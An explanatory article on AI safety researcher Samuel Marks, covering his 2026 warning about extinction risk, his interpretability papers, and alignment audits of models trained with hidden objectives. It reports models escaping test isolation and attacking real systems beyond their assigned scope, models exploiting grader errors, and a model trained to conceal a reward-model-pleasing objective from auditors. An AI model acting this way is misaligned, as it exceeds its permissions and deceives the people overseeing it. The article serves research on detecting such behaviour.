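# Samuel Marks: feature circuits, alignment auditing and language model personas

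## Who Samuel Marks is and how he sees the risk from AI

Samuel Marks is an AI safety researcher who leads the Cognitive Oversight team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His best-known papers, nearly all co-written, are about interpreting the internal workings of AI models, finding their hidden objectives, and understanding the character they take on as assistants. In September 2026 he reached a much wider public when he wrote that the people who build AI believe it could cause human extinction.

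Marks entered the field through MATS, a program that places new researchers with experienced mentors. MATS's profile *Sam Marks* lists him in the summer 2022 cohort, the program's first at full scale. Its 31 fellows worked online for five weeks and in Berkeley for eight. He then did postdoctoral research under David Bau at Northeastern University on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. His team at Anthropic, part of the larger Alignment Science group, works on honesty, audits of models and better ways to supervise them.

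The systems at issue are large language models (LLMs), the neural networks on which companies build AI assistants. Developers train these models in two stages rather than writing down the rules they will follow. In pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. In post-training, developers train it further to behave as an assistant. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and developers train a second network, a reward model, to imitate those ratings. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. Fine-tuning is the general name for further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

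### The post of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday, 8 September (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Marks shared Coxon's thread, recommended it and added his own view in five points, writing in a personal capacity. The journalist Andy Revkin reprinted Marks's post in full in his newsletter of 9 September, *Are We Cooked?* (2026).

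Marks said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that senior employees tend to worry more than junior ones. By his account, developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible developers who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He said nobody can program an AI system to behave as desired, the way one programs ordinary software, and that these systems "frequently severely misbehave". He cited recent cases in which models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, though no one had asked them to. Current methods, he said, can nudge a model towards better behavior, but none can robustly align it, which would mean making its aims and conduct reliably match what people want.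 He added that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" to learn how to build AI more safely. He said he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make the extinction-level outcomes less likely.

The third point is harsher than what Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, had written ten months earlier. The break-ins happened between the two statements. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" and worried about future ones. He thanked Marks, among other colleagues, for comments and discussion.

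### The plan to let models align their successors

"Insofar as there is a plan," Marks wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align the next generation better than people can align the present one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope stronger models will work out how to make later models safe, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just proposed a version of this idea. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Hubinger said more bluntly that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.

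Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which Marks posted for his team in January 2025, uses R* for a perfect scoring signal, one that rewards an answer only if it is correct. Developers have only an imperfect substitute, R, which rewards answers that fallible people judge to be correct. A sufficiently capable model can learn to predict where the graders go wrong (R − R*), and training on R will then reward it for exploiting their mistakes. The document compares this to a student who knows more than the teacher and writes what will earn a high grade, even when the student knows it is false. One proposed remedy, recursive oversight, uses assistants trained on R to help build a better signal, R′, then repeats the process to get R″, and so on.

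Marks's plan applies the same bootstrapping to whole generations of models, and it works only if each round brings the signal closer to R*. If the first assistants have already learned to exploit the graders' mistakes, they may carry those mistakes into R′, and the people checking their work are the same people whose blind spots they have learned. The plan also needs the models to become good at alignment research before they can do great damage. This condition depends on timing, so it leads directly to the wish to slow down.

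### What the open letter asks for

Marks offered the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, as evidence of that wish. Its signers, all employees of leading AI companies, warn that automated AI research could push capabilities ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing this research. A copy of the signatory list saved on the day of publication by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, including Marks and Coxon, with 533 from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures the next day, and by 9 September Revkin gave the number as 1,386.

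Marks described slowing down as the letter's intent, but the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signers' comments also differ, so a signature is weak evidence that someone wants to slow down now. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the present pace is dangerous yet and wants slowing down kept as an option, while his colleague Luke Bennett sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

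In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passed on a rough calculation from late July, using LinkedIn headcounts, that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's and DeepMind's. "Many" is fair as a count of people, but they were a minority of staff, though some who agreed may have had reasons not to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was far too soft. He argued that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse.

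### Newport's and Lambert's objections

The computer scientist and author Cal Newport attacked the Anthropic posts the day after Coxon resigned. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that "AI" is the wrong name for the danger. He thinks Hubinger and Marks fear one kind of agent. An agent, as he describes it, is a conventional program that asks an LLM what to do next, carries out the answer and repeats. He considers most agents harmless, citing an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of coding-agent records that found no high-severity incident. The dangerous kind, he says, are those whose developers remove the LLM's safeguards, supply hacking tools, put few limits on the agent's actions and leave it running for days without supervision. Newport says companies could stop building these tomorrow with almost no loss of revenue, and he guesses that they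 continue because of a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence. He doubts that LLM agents can become superintelligent on their own.

Newport quotes only the opening of Marks's post. He accuses the Anthropic staff of having "no interest in stopping", which is hard to reconcile with Marks's fifth point or with the letter Marks signed. Their main disagreement is about money. Marks thinks commercial pressure helps keep the race going, while Newport thinks the companies are acting against their market interest. Newport gives no figures for this, and the claim matters because a company that could stop at no cost would not need governments to arrange a joint slowdown. The two men agree more about the systems themselves than the title suggests, since Newport also calls LLM output unpredictable and expects harm when agents get powerful tools.

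Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was criticizing Coxon and Hubinger and did not mention Marks, but his argument also applies to Marks's first point. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and would rather talk about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks. The case for catastrophe usually depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and build ever better versions of themselves. Lambert instead expects "lossy self-improvement". He thinks models will greatly speed up some research, but people will still have to allocate resources and make decisions, and the models will remain weak in intuition and creativity. He accepts that a substantial group of lab employees sincerely share Coxon's views. But he thinks many of them, especially at Anthropic, live in a closed culture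 that distorts their judgment, even though they have forecast AI progress better than he did.

Lambert's skepticism raises a problem for the plan Marks described, because a model too limited to transform AI research in general would probably also be of limited use in alignment research. But slower progress would give people more time to do that work themselves.

Marks appears not to have answered either critic in public. Revkin asked him on X why the worry seemed limited to private companies when states such as China have their own efforts. Revkin promised to post any reply, but his newsletter doesn't include one.

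### Beliefs inside the labs and evidence about the systems

Three of Marks's five points, on extinction fears, the race and the wish to slow down, report what people in AI companies think. He is well placed to know, and others support his account. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The worry extends beyond the labs. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. There is less evidence for the claim that concern rises with seniority. Chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, and Mowshowitz notes that the best-known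 names signed at a much higher rate than staff overall, but signing does not show how worried someone is.

Even a perfect poll of the labs would not show whether the fears are justified, because people who expect catastrophe may be more likely to take safety jobs, and colleagues influence one another. The more than 100 million views that Coxon's post received within days don't settle the question either. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a belief becomes more plausible because people keep encountering it, and notes that this can happen to true warnings as easily as to false ones.

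The claim that models misbehave severely, by contrast, rests on incidents that outsiders can examine. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) describes two sets of them. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests, but the company had mistakenly left those test environments connected to the internet. Marks's phrase about models hacking their way out of secure environments therefore fits the OpenAI case better than those at Anthropic, his own employer.

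In July, Anthropic attributed three of its own incidents mainly to operational failure. In September, after finding a fourth, it gave more weight to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, regards the incidents so far as generally security incidents, and thinks better security practice may be the more attainable remedy. Lambert sees models pursuing an assigned task in ways nobody had foreseen. A reader replied to his essay with a finding from METR and Redwood, two organizations that study AI risk, that the agents knew attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and that this very rarely held them back. The finding favors Marks's view, since better security would not have changed what the agents were willing to do. Extinction is a much larger claim, and his post offers no argument for it beyond his colleagues'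 beliefs.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Marks posted the recommendations on the forum LessWrong on 10 January 2025. Members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team each described problems they thought important, and the team offered the collection as a "tasting menu", without ranking the entries. The researchers wrote that the main reason AI systems did not yet pose a catastrophic risk was that they lacked the capabilities, and that leading models generally behaved well even on unusual prompts. But they already doubted that good behavior in the laboratory would be enough to justify using a more dangerous model widely. Several entries match what Marks has worked on since, including honesty, the influence of a model's persona, and model cognition. On model cognition, the team wanted to check whether a model reaches its outputs "for the right reason".

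To check a model's reasons, researchers have to look at more than its answers. As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that tends to stand for one concept a person can name. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a classifier that detects a property such as truth from the activations along one direction. Different features involve the same numbers, so researchers also train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into a few active features at a time. According to the 2025 document, activations are worth monitoring because they correspond to the model's own reasoning and the model has difficulty controlling them, but a monitor trained on artificial examples may fail on what a real model produces.

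Judging a model in this way is called cognitive oversight. According to MATS's *Samuel Marks*, it aims to supervise AI systems by asking whether anything is suspicious about the processes behind their behavior, even when the behavior looks fine. Interpretability is one way to do this, and carefully questioning a model about its thinking and motives is another.

Suppose developers train two models on questions that human graders can mark. One learns to say what is true, and the other learns to say what the graders will accept. Wherever the graders are right, the two models give the same answers and scores, so testing on those questions can't tell them apart. Marks had raised this problem in April 2024, in a post about classifiers that behave identically. The models differ only where the graders are wrong, and there the model that says what the graders will accept scores higher.

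## Truth directions and sparse feature circuits

If one model answers according to the truth and another according to what graders will accept, the difference should show up somewhere in their activations. One of Marks's early papers addresses the narrower question of whether an LLM has a direction for truth at all.

### The Geometry of Truth

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks, the first author, and Max Tegmark of MIT wrote sets of short statements about facts that a model had very likely learned. Each set followed one template, such as naming a city's country ("The city of Paris is in France"), comparing two numbers, or giving the meaning of a Spanish word. Other sets negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or". They ran the statements through three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and recorded the activations at the end of each statement.

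Their probe subtracts the mean activation of the false statements, μ⁻, from the mean activation of the true ones, μ⁺. The difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is the truth direction, and the probe classifies a new statement as true if its activation points along θ rather than against it. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95 percent accuracy. A model trained to predict text might only separate likely sentences from unlikely ones, so the researchers also trained probes on likely and unlikely nonfactual text. Those probes did worse than chance on some sets where true statements tend to be improbable.

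To test whether the model uses the direction, they gave it a few statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, then an unlabeled one, and added the direction to the activations at the end of the unlabeled statement. On their scale, 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction learned from cities and their negations scored 0.85. The direction found by logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, scored 0.33, though it classified the statements about equally well.

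The direction learned from likely and unlikely text also scored about 0.70, perhaps because true translations are usually probable. Because the statements were uncontroversial, the experiment can't distinguish truth from common belief, which is the distinction that matters when graders are wrong.

Later tests found limits to how well such directions generalize. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple facts about cities in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the later layers of their main model, the probes also worked on negations and conjunctions, but they failed when the model had to count how many cities in a list were in Germany. A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, where 0.5 is chance, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The harder statements were also longer,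 so length may explain some of the failure.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied classifiers that predict whether a model's own answers are correct, and found that those trained on one task do not transfer to others. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports nearly unrelated directions for three kinds of question in five models. These results don't contradict Marks and Tegmark's, because Marks and Tegmark had excluded question answering from their definition of truth. But a probe trained on easy facts gives little assurance about hard questions, where graders are most likely to err.

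### How to find a sparse feature circuit

To use a linear probe, researchers must also know in advance which concept they are looking for and have labeled examples of it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead start from features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find without labels, and identify which of them cause a given behavior. Marks is the first of six authors, and he and Aaron Mueller are the corresponding authors. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added a larger model in the version they presented at the ICLR conference.

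Their main example is subject-verb agreement: after "The teacher" a model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". First, an SAE rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few active features and a remainder:

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active it is, and b is a constant. The remainder ε(x) is the SAE error, the part of the activation that the features don't capture. It accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the 2024 experiments. The researchers keep the errors, so the rewritten network computes exactly what the original did. Features and errors become nodes in a graph of that computation.

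Next they choose a number m that measures the behavior, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model on a clean input, "The teacher", and on a contrasting one, "The teachers". The indirect effect (IE) of a node a is the change in m on the clean input when they give that node, and no other, the value it has on the contrasting input:

IE = m(clean input, with a set to its contrasting value) − m(clean input)

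An exact calculation needs a separate run for every node, and the SAEs for the smaller model have 64 features for every number in an activation. So the researchers use the gradient, the rate at which m changes as the node's value changes:

IE ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_contrast − a_clean)

Two forward passes through the network and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. It assumes that m changes linearly, which leads to underestimates in the earliest layers. The researchers therefore averaged the gradient at ten points between the two values, which is slower but more accurate. They then averaged the effects over many sentence pairs and kept the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeded a threshold. They selected the connections between these nodes using a similar estimate with its own threshold.

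Two tests show how much of the behavior the resulting circuit C explains. For faithfulness, the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measure how much of the behavior survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average, so a perfect circuit scores 1. The completeness test disables the circuit and leaves everything else in place. If the circuit has captured everything relevant, the remainder should score 0.

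About 100 nodes explained most of the behavior in Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, and about 500 did so in Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has roughly 2 billion. When the researchers used individual neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the behavior. Disabling only a few feature nodes eliminated the behavior. These scores exclude the first third of each circuit because early nodes respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words.

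The researchers also interpreted some circuits by hand. In "The girls that the teacher sees", the model must match the next verb to "girls" rather than the nearer noun, "teacher". Some features detect that the main subject is plural and directly favor plural verbs. Others detect the end of the clause about the teacher and carry the information about the subject to that point. Gemma also has features that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural until the phrase ends. To keep the circuits readable, the researchers limited them to 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. At that size faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning the circuits account for about a fifth of the behavior.

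SAE errors are a more general problem. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit needs SAEs at several layers, which may increase the damage. Marks and colleagues avoid this damage by keeping the errors as nodes, but nobody can interpret those nodes. When they removed the errors from the residual stream, the main channel between layers, the model's performance fell severely.

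They also automated the search. They grouped passages of text by how Pythia processed them and computed circuits for thousands of narrow behaviors, such as continuing a numbered list. Marks admitted soon afterwards that some of these behaviors did not seem real and that he had no good way to judge the quality of the results.

### Classifiers that behave identically

Marks wanted to use circuits to address a problem he described in an April 2024 post. The problem involves two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, that agree on every input for which developers have trusted labels. They reach those answers for different reasons and diverge on a wider range of inputs.

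Since C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every labeled x, more examples of the same kind won't help tell the classifiers apart. Distinguishing them by behavior would require a correctly labeled input on which they disagree, and the problem assumes that nobody has one. In the harder version, developers don't even have access to unlabeled inputs on which the two disagree.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) analyzes a related problem for LLMs in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If a model can detect signs of an evaluation and adjust to them, different hypotheses about its underlying alignment can predict the same behavior in every test.

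Examining a model's internals offers a way around this, because different computations can produce the same answer. A classifier that relies on gender has to represent gender somewhere, and researchers can look for that representation even when relying on gender gives the right answer.

### SHIFT and the profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* includes a small test of this idea using short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by learning either profession or gender. The researchers trained a simple classification layer on each model's activations, then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

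Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), first finds the circuit behind the classifier's answers on the training set. A person then looks at the texts that most activate each feature, judges whether the feature is relevant to the task, and sets the irrelevant features to zero. In Pythia, the researchers rejected 55 of 67 features, many of which responded to gendered language. In Gemma, they rejected 43 of 46. As an optional last step, they retrained the classification layer on the same biased training set.

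The table gives the percentages that Marks and colleagues report for the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
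| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
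| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data itself. The concept bottleneck, a rival method that classifies each text by its similarity to a list of concepts, came fairly close. In Gemma, the concept bottleneck did much better than SHIFT did without retraining, because removing the features also damaged the model's performance. Retraining repaired the damage without bringing the bias back, presumably because the new classification layer could no longer rely on the gender features.

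The choice of features mattered, since removing the same number at random changed almost nothing. In Pythia, removing the features that people chose gave the same overall accuracy as removing features chosen with the balanced labels. But gender is easy for a person to spot, and Marks and colleagues warn that different people may label the same feature differently. A reader of the April 2024 post pointed out that the researchers had interpreted the features using a large general collection of text, which presumably includes male nurses and female professors. The method may therefore have relied indirectly on examples that separate gender from profession. Marks answered that the biased biographies alone would have been enough to recognize a feature that responds to female pronouns, though he agreed that subtler features could be harder to recognize.

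Marks expected the method to fail in the case closer to his main worry, where one classifier tracks the truth and the other tracks human belief. A person would have to tell a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans", and the same texts might activate both. People label features by looking at what activates them and what outputs they promote, so they would face the original problem again, with features instead of classifiers.

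Marks was more hopeful about detecting measurement tampering, where a model learns to make the sensors show success instead of achieving it. If a model's judgment that a vault is safe always depends on what the cameras will show, a feature for cameras would be a clear warning sign.

Both test models were also much smaller than commercial systems. According to the 2024 paper, the main obstacle to using the method on larger models is the compute needed to train SAEs.

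### The case for downstream tasks

A year later, Marks argued in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025) that more researchers should test their insights on problems outside interpretability. He worried that an insight may be an illusion. For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, look just as convincing when the network is untrained and its weights are random. He also worried that an insight may be real but too minor to matter.

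Marks argued that both worries are less likely to apply if a method solves even a toy problem better than other approaches. The goal must be stated without mentioning interpretability, as in "make this model more honest" rather than "find the circuit for this behavior." The comparison should also be fair. For example, a new method for making a model more honest should be tested against telling the model to be honest and against fine-tuning it on the same data.

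By this standard, SHIFT is weaker than it first appeared. Marks reported in the same post that he had recently learned of a much simpler method, deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training a classifier, that gets competitive results. He said he would worry that SHIFT was "fancy token deletion" until someone found a task where SHIFT worked and deleting words did not. He also conceded that SHIFT would do worse than collecting or generating data that separates gender from profession, when that is an option.

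SAEs did badly in another comparison that month, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on SAE features. Marks thought this showed a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where there had been little reason to expect it to help. A probe can learn the distinction directly from labeled examples, whereas an SAE learns its features without those labels. His follow-up post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, states the general rule that standard machine learning is the better tool for problems that people can readily detect from behavior.

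The rule is consistent with the argument about identical classifiers, but it makes the usefulness of SAEs harder to show. SAEs should help most when there are no trusted labels, but without such labels it is hard to check whether they have helped. Researchers can get around this by hiding the labels from whoever uses the method, as the biography experiment did, but only for problems whose answer someone already knows.

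In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues similarly argue that the field needs good evaluation criteria more than new methods, and that it should judge insights by the concrete decisions they make possible. One commenter on Marks's post disagreed with him, arguing that information theory's elegance was the best sign of how widely useful it would be. Marks replied that many elegant mathematical structures have no use.

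### Where the field stands

At the end of 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly relevant to AI safety. They now measure progress with empirical feedback. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he was influenced partly by Anthropic's interpretability work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized when it was being tested.

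SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 includes a new variant from the company's fellows program. But in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, questions the reason for having them. He argues that networks tangle unrelated concepts together less than the field came to believe, and that people can understand most neurons directly. In the last layer of improved image models, he finds 99 to 100 percent of neurons easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues had found almost none of the relevant neurons readable in the SHIFT experiment, which used different and smaller language models. If Cammarata is right about large language models, researchers could look for circuits without SAEs and the errors they introduce.

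Marks has also worked on a replacement for feature labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong contributed equally, and Marks is the last-listed author. The descriptions replace the SAE's list of features, so researchers don't have to work out what each feature means. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so researchers still have to check them by other means.

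On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which is separate from the one Marks leads, described a similar change of direction. For years the team had mainly aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so relying on what they write is riskier. Another is that investigations of serious misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

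According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems based on tools of this kind, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

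## Auditing models for hidden objectives

An auditing game tests tools like these. A red team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Their investigation is an alignment audit, a systematic search for undesired objectives or behaviors.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that the company's Alignment Science and Interpretability teams ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Marks is the first-listed author of the full paper, followed by Johannes Treutlein and Trenton Bricken.

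### The planted objective

The red team wanted a model whose objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. The recommendations Marks had posted two months earlier included a worry about models exploiting graders' mistakes, and this objective is a concrete example.

The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude on model-written documents that presented all 52 biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them, leaving five that it had only read about.

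Although this training covered only 47 of the biases, the model also exploited the remaining five, along with new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. These behaviors have nothing in common except that the model had learned that reward models favor them, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired the general objective rather than 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted to this objective, so they also trained it not to.

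### Four teams and one missing dataset

Four teams investigated the model, and three could also search a sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

Of the four teams, only the three with the data succeeded. All three found the small set of documents about reward models. They could then read the list of biases there or ask the model what it knew about them. On the best team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes.

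Talking to the model also gave some clues. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and it sometimes revealed more when auditors supplied the opening words of its answer. It also revealed more when the researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation, because it had been trained for secrecy only in the assistant's responses.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how four teams did in one game. Access to training data mattered so much partly because of how the researchers planted the objective. A flaw that arises by accident may not be traceable to a small set of training documents.

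### Semantic search and the chocolate omelette

The best team used SAEs. It gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, then searched the active features until it found one that responded to documents about reward-model bias. A semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, found the documents just as well from the same sentence. The sentence and the documents both discuss AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so matching them requires no information from inside the model, although the researchers first thought they had extracted something the model was hiding.

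The chocolate recipe is a better test because an auditor who searches the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe will find only more recipes. However, some of the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe relate to reward-model bias. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. Marks had wanted this kind of evidence for SHIFT, namely a task where SAEs succeed and working with the text alone does not. This is still one example, and Anthropic said the work had not shown whether interpretability helps in real audits.

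Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, including Marks, rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). When researchers had the original model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 percent of samples revealed information about the biases. When they had it write the user's messages, 1.2 percent did. Both methods essentially failed on the rebuilt model.

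One SAE feature activated on the words where the rebuilt model exploited a bias, although the SAE had not been trained on the documents. But the feature also activated on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that can start afresh any number of times. Bricken is the first author and Marks the last. An investigator agent solved the 2025 game in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. The rate rose to 42 percent when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Another agent searched widely for concerning behavior and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to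 review the many transcripts it produced.

That October, Anthropic released *Petri*, a similar tool that other researchers could use. It holds varied conversations with a model and begins analyzing the transcripts. Marks is not among its authors. Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

Marks thought the most important result of the July work was that researchers could now measure how much each tool helps an agent. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, posted in August 2025, he compared alignment research with neural network design. Network designers agree that predicting text better with the same computing power is progress. Alignment researchers have no such shared measure, so they argue about which approaches work and defer to a few prominent people.

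Marks proposed that auditing researchers build tools that raise auditing agents' success rate on a standard set of test models. For example, someone developing a method for comparing two models would give it to an agent and test whether the agent more often discovers that one of them has become misaligned.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. He argued that great advances change a field's concepts, so nobody can choose the right measure beforehand, and that a bad measure is worse than none. Marks agreed about bad measures but said he was defending one particular measure, which Ngo had not shown to be bad. Marks's colleague Fabien Roger argued that most of the difficulty and value lies in building good test models. He expected most tools to either succeed or fail on a given model, so he cared less about raising an agent's success rate from 50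 to 60 percent.

Marks accepted that building the models was the hard part. At the time, the only good model for open-ended audits was the one from the 2025 game. He estimated that building it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought he could now make another in 1.5 to 3 months. The July team had used the same model to develop and test their agents, which he called "a massive no-no".

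### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) supplied many more test models. Abhay Sheshadri led the project, and Marks is one of the senior authors. The team planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and skepticism towards AI regulation. They planted each behavior using either conversations that show it or documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior, using two methods, one more effective than the other. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

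An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and finished with up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers compared 13 tool configurations and ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration. The agent could always chat with the model, and in all but one configuration it also had an additional tool.

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent prompts the model. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, user sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside any conversation. In the assisted versions, another model writes many varied prompts and gives the agent all the results. The table shows success rates from the current version of the paper.

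| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, unassisted | 34.5–35.0 |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0 |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2 |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

In the March announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues had put the baseline at about 37 percent and the best black-box tools above 50.

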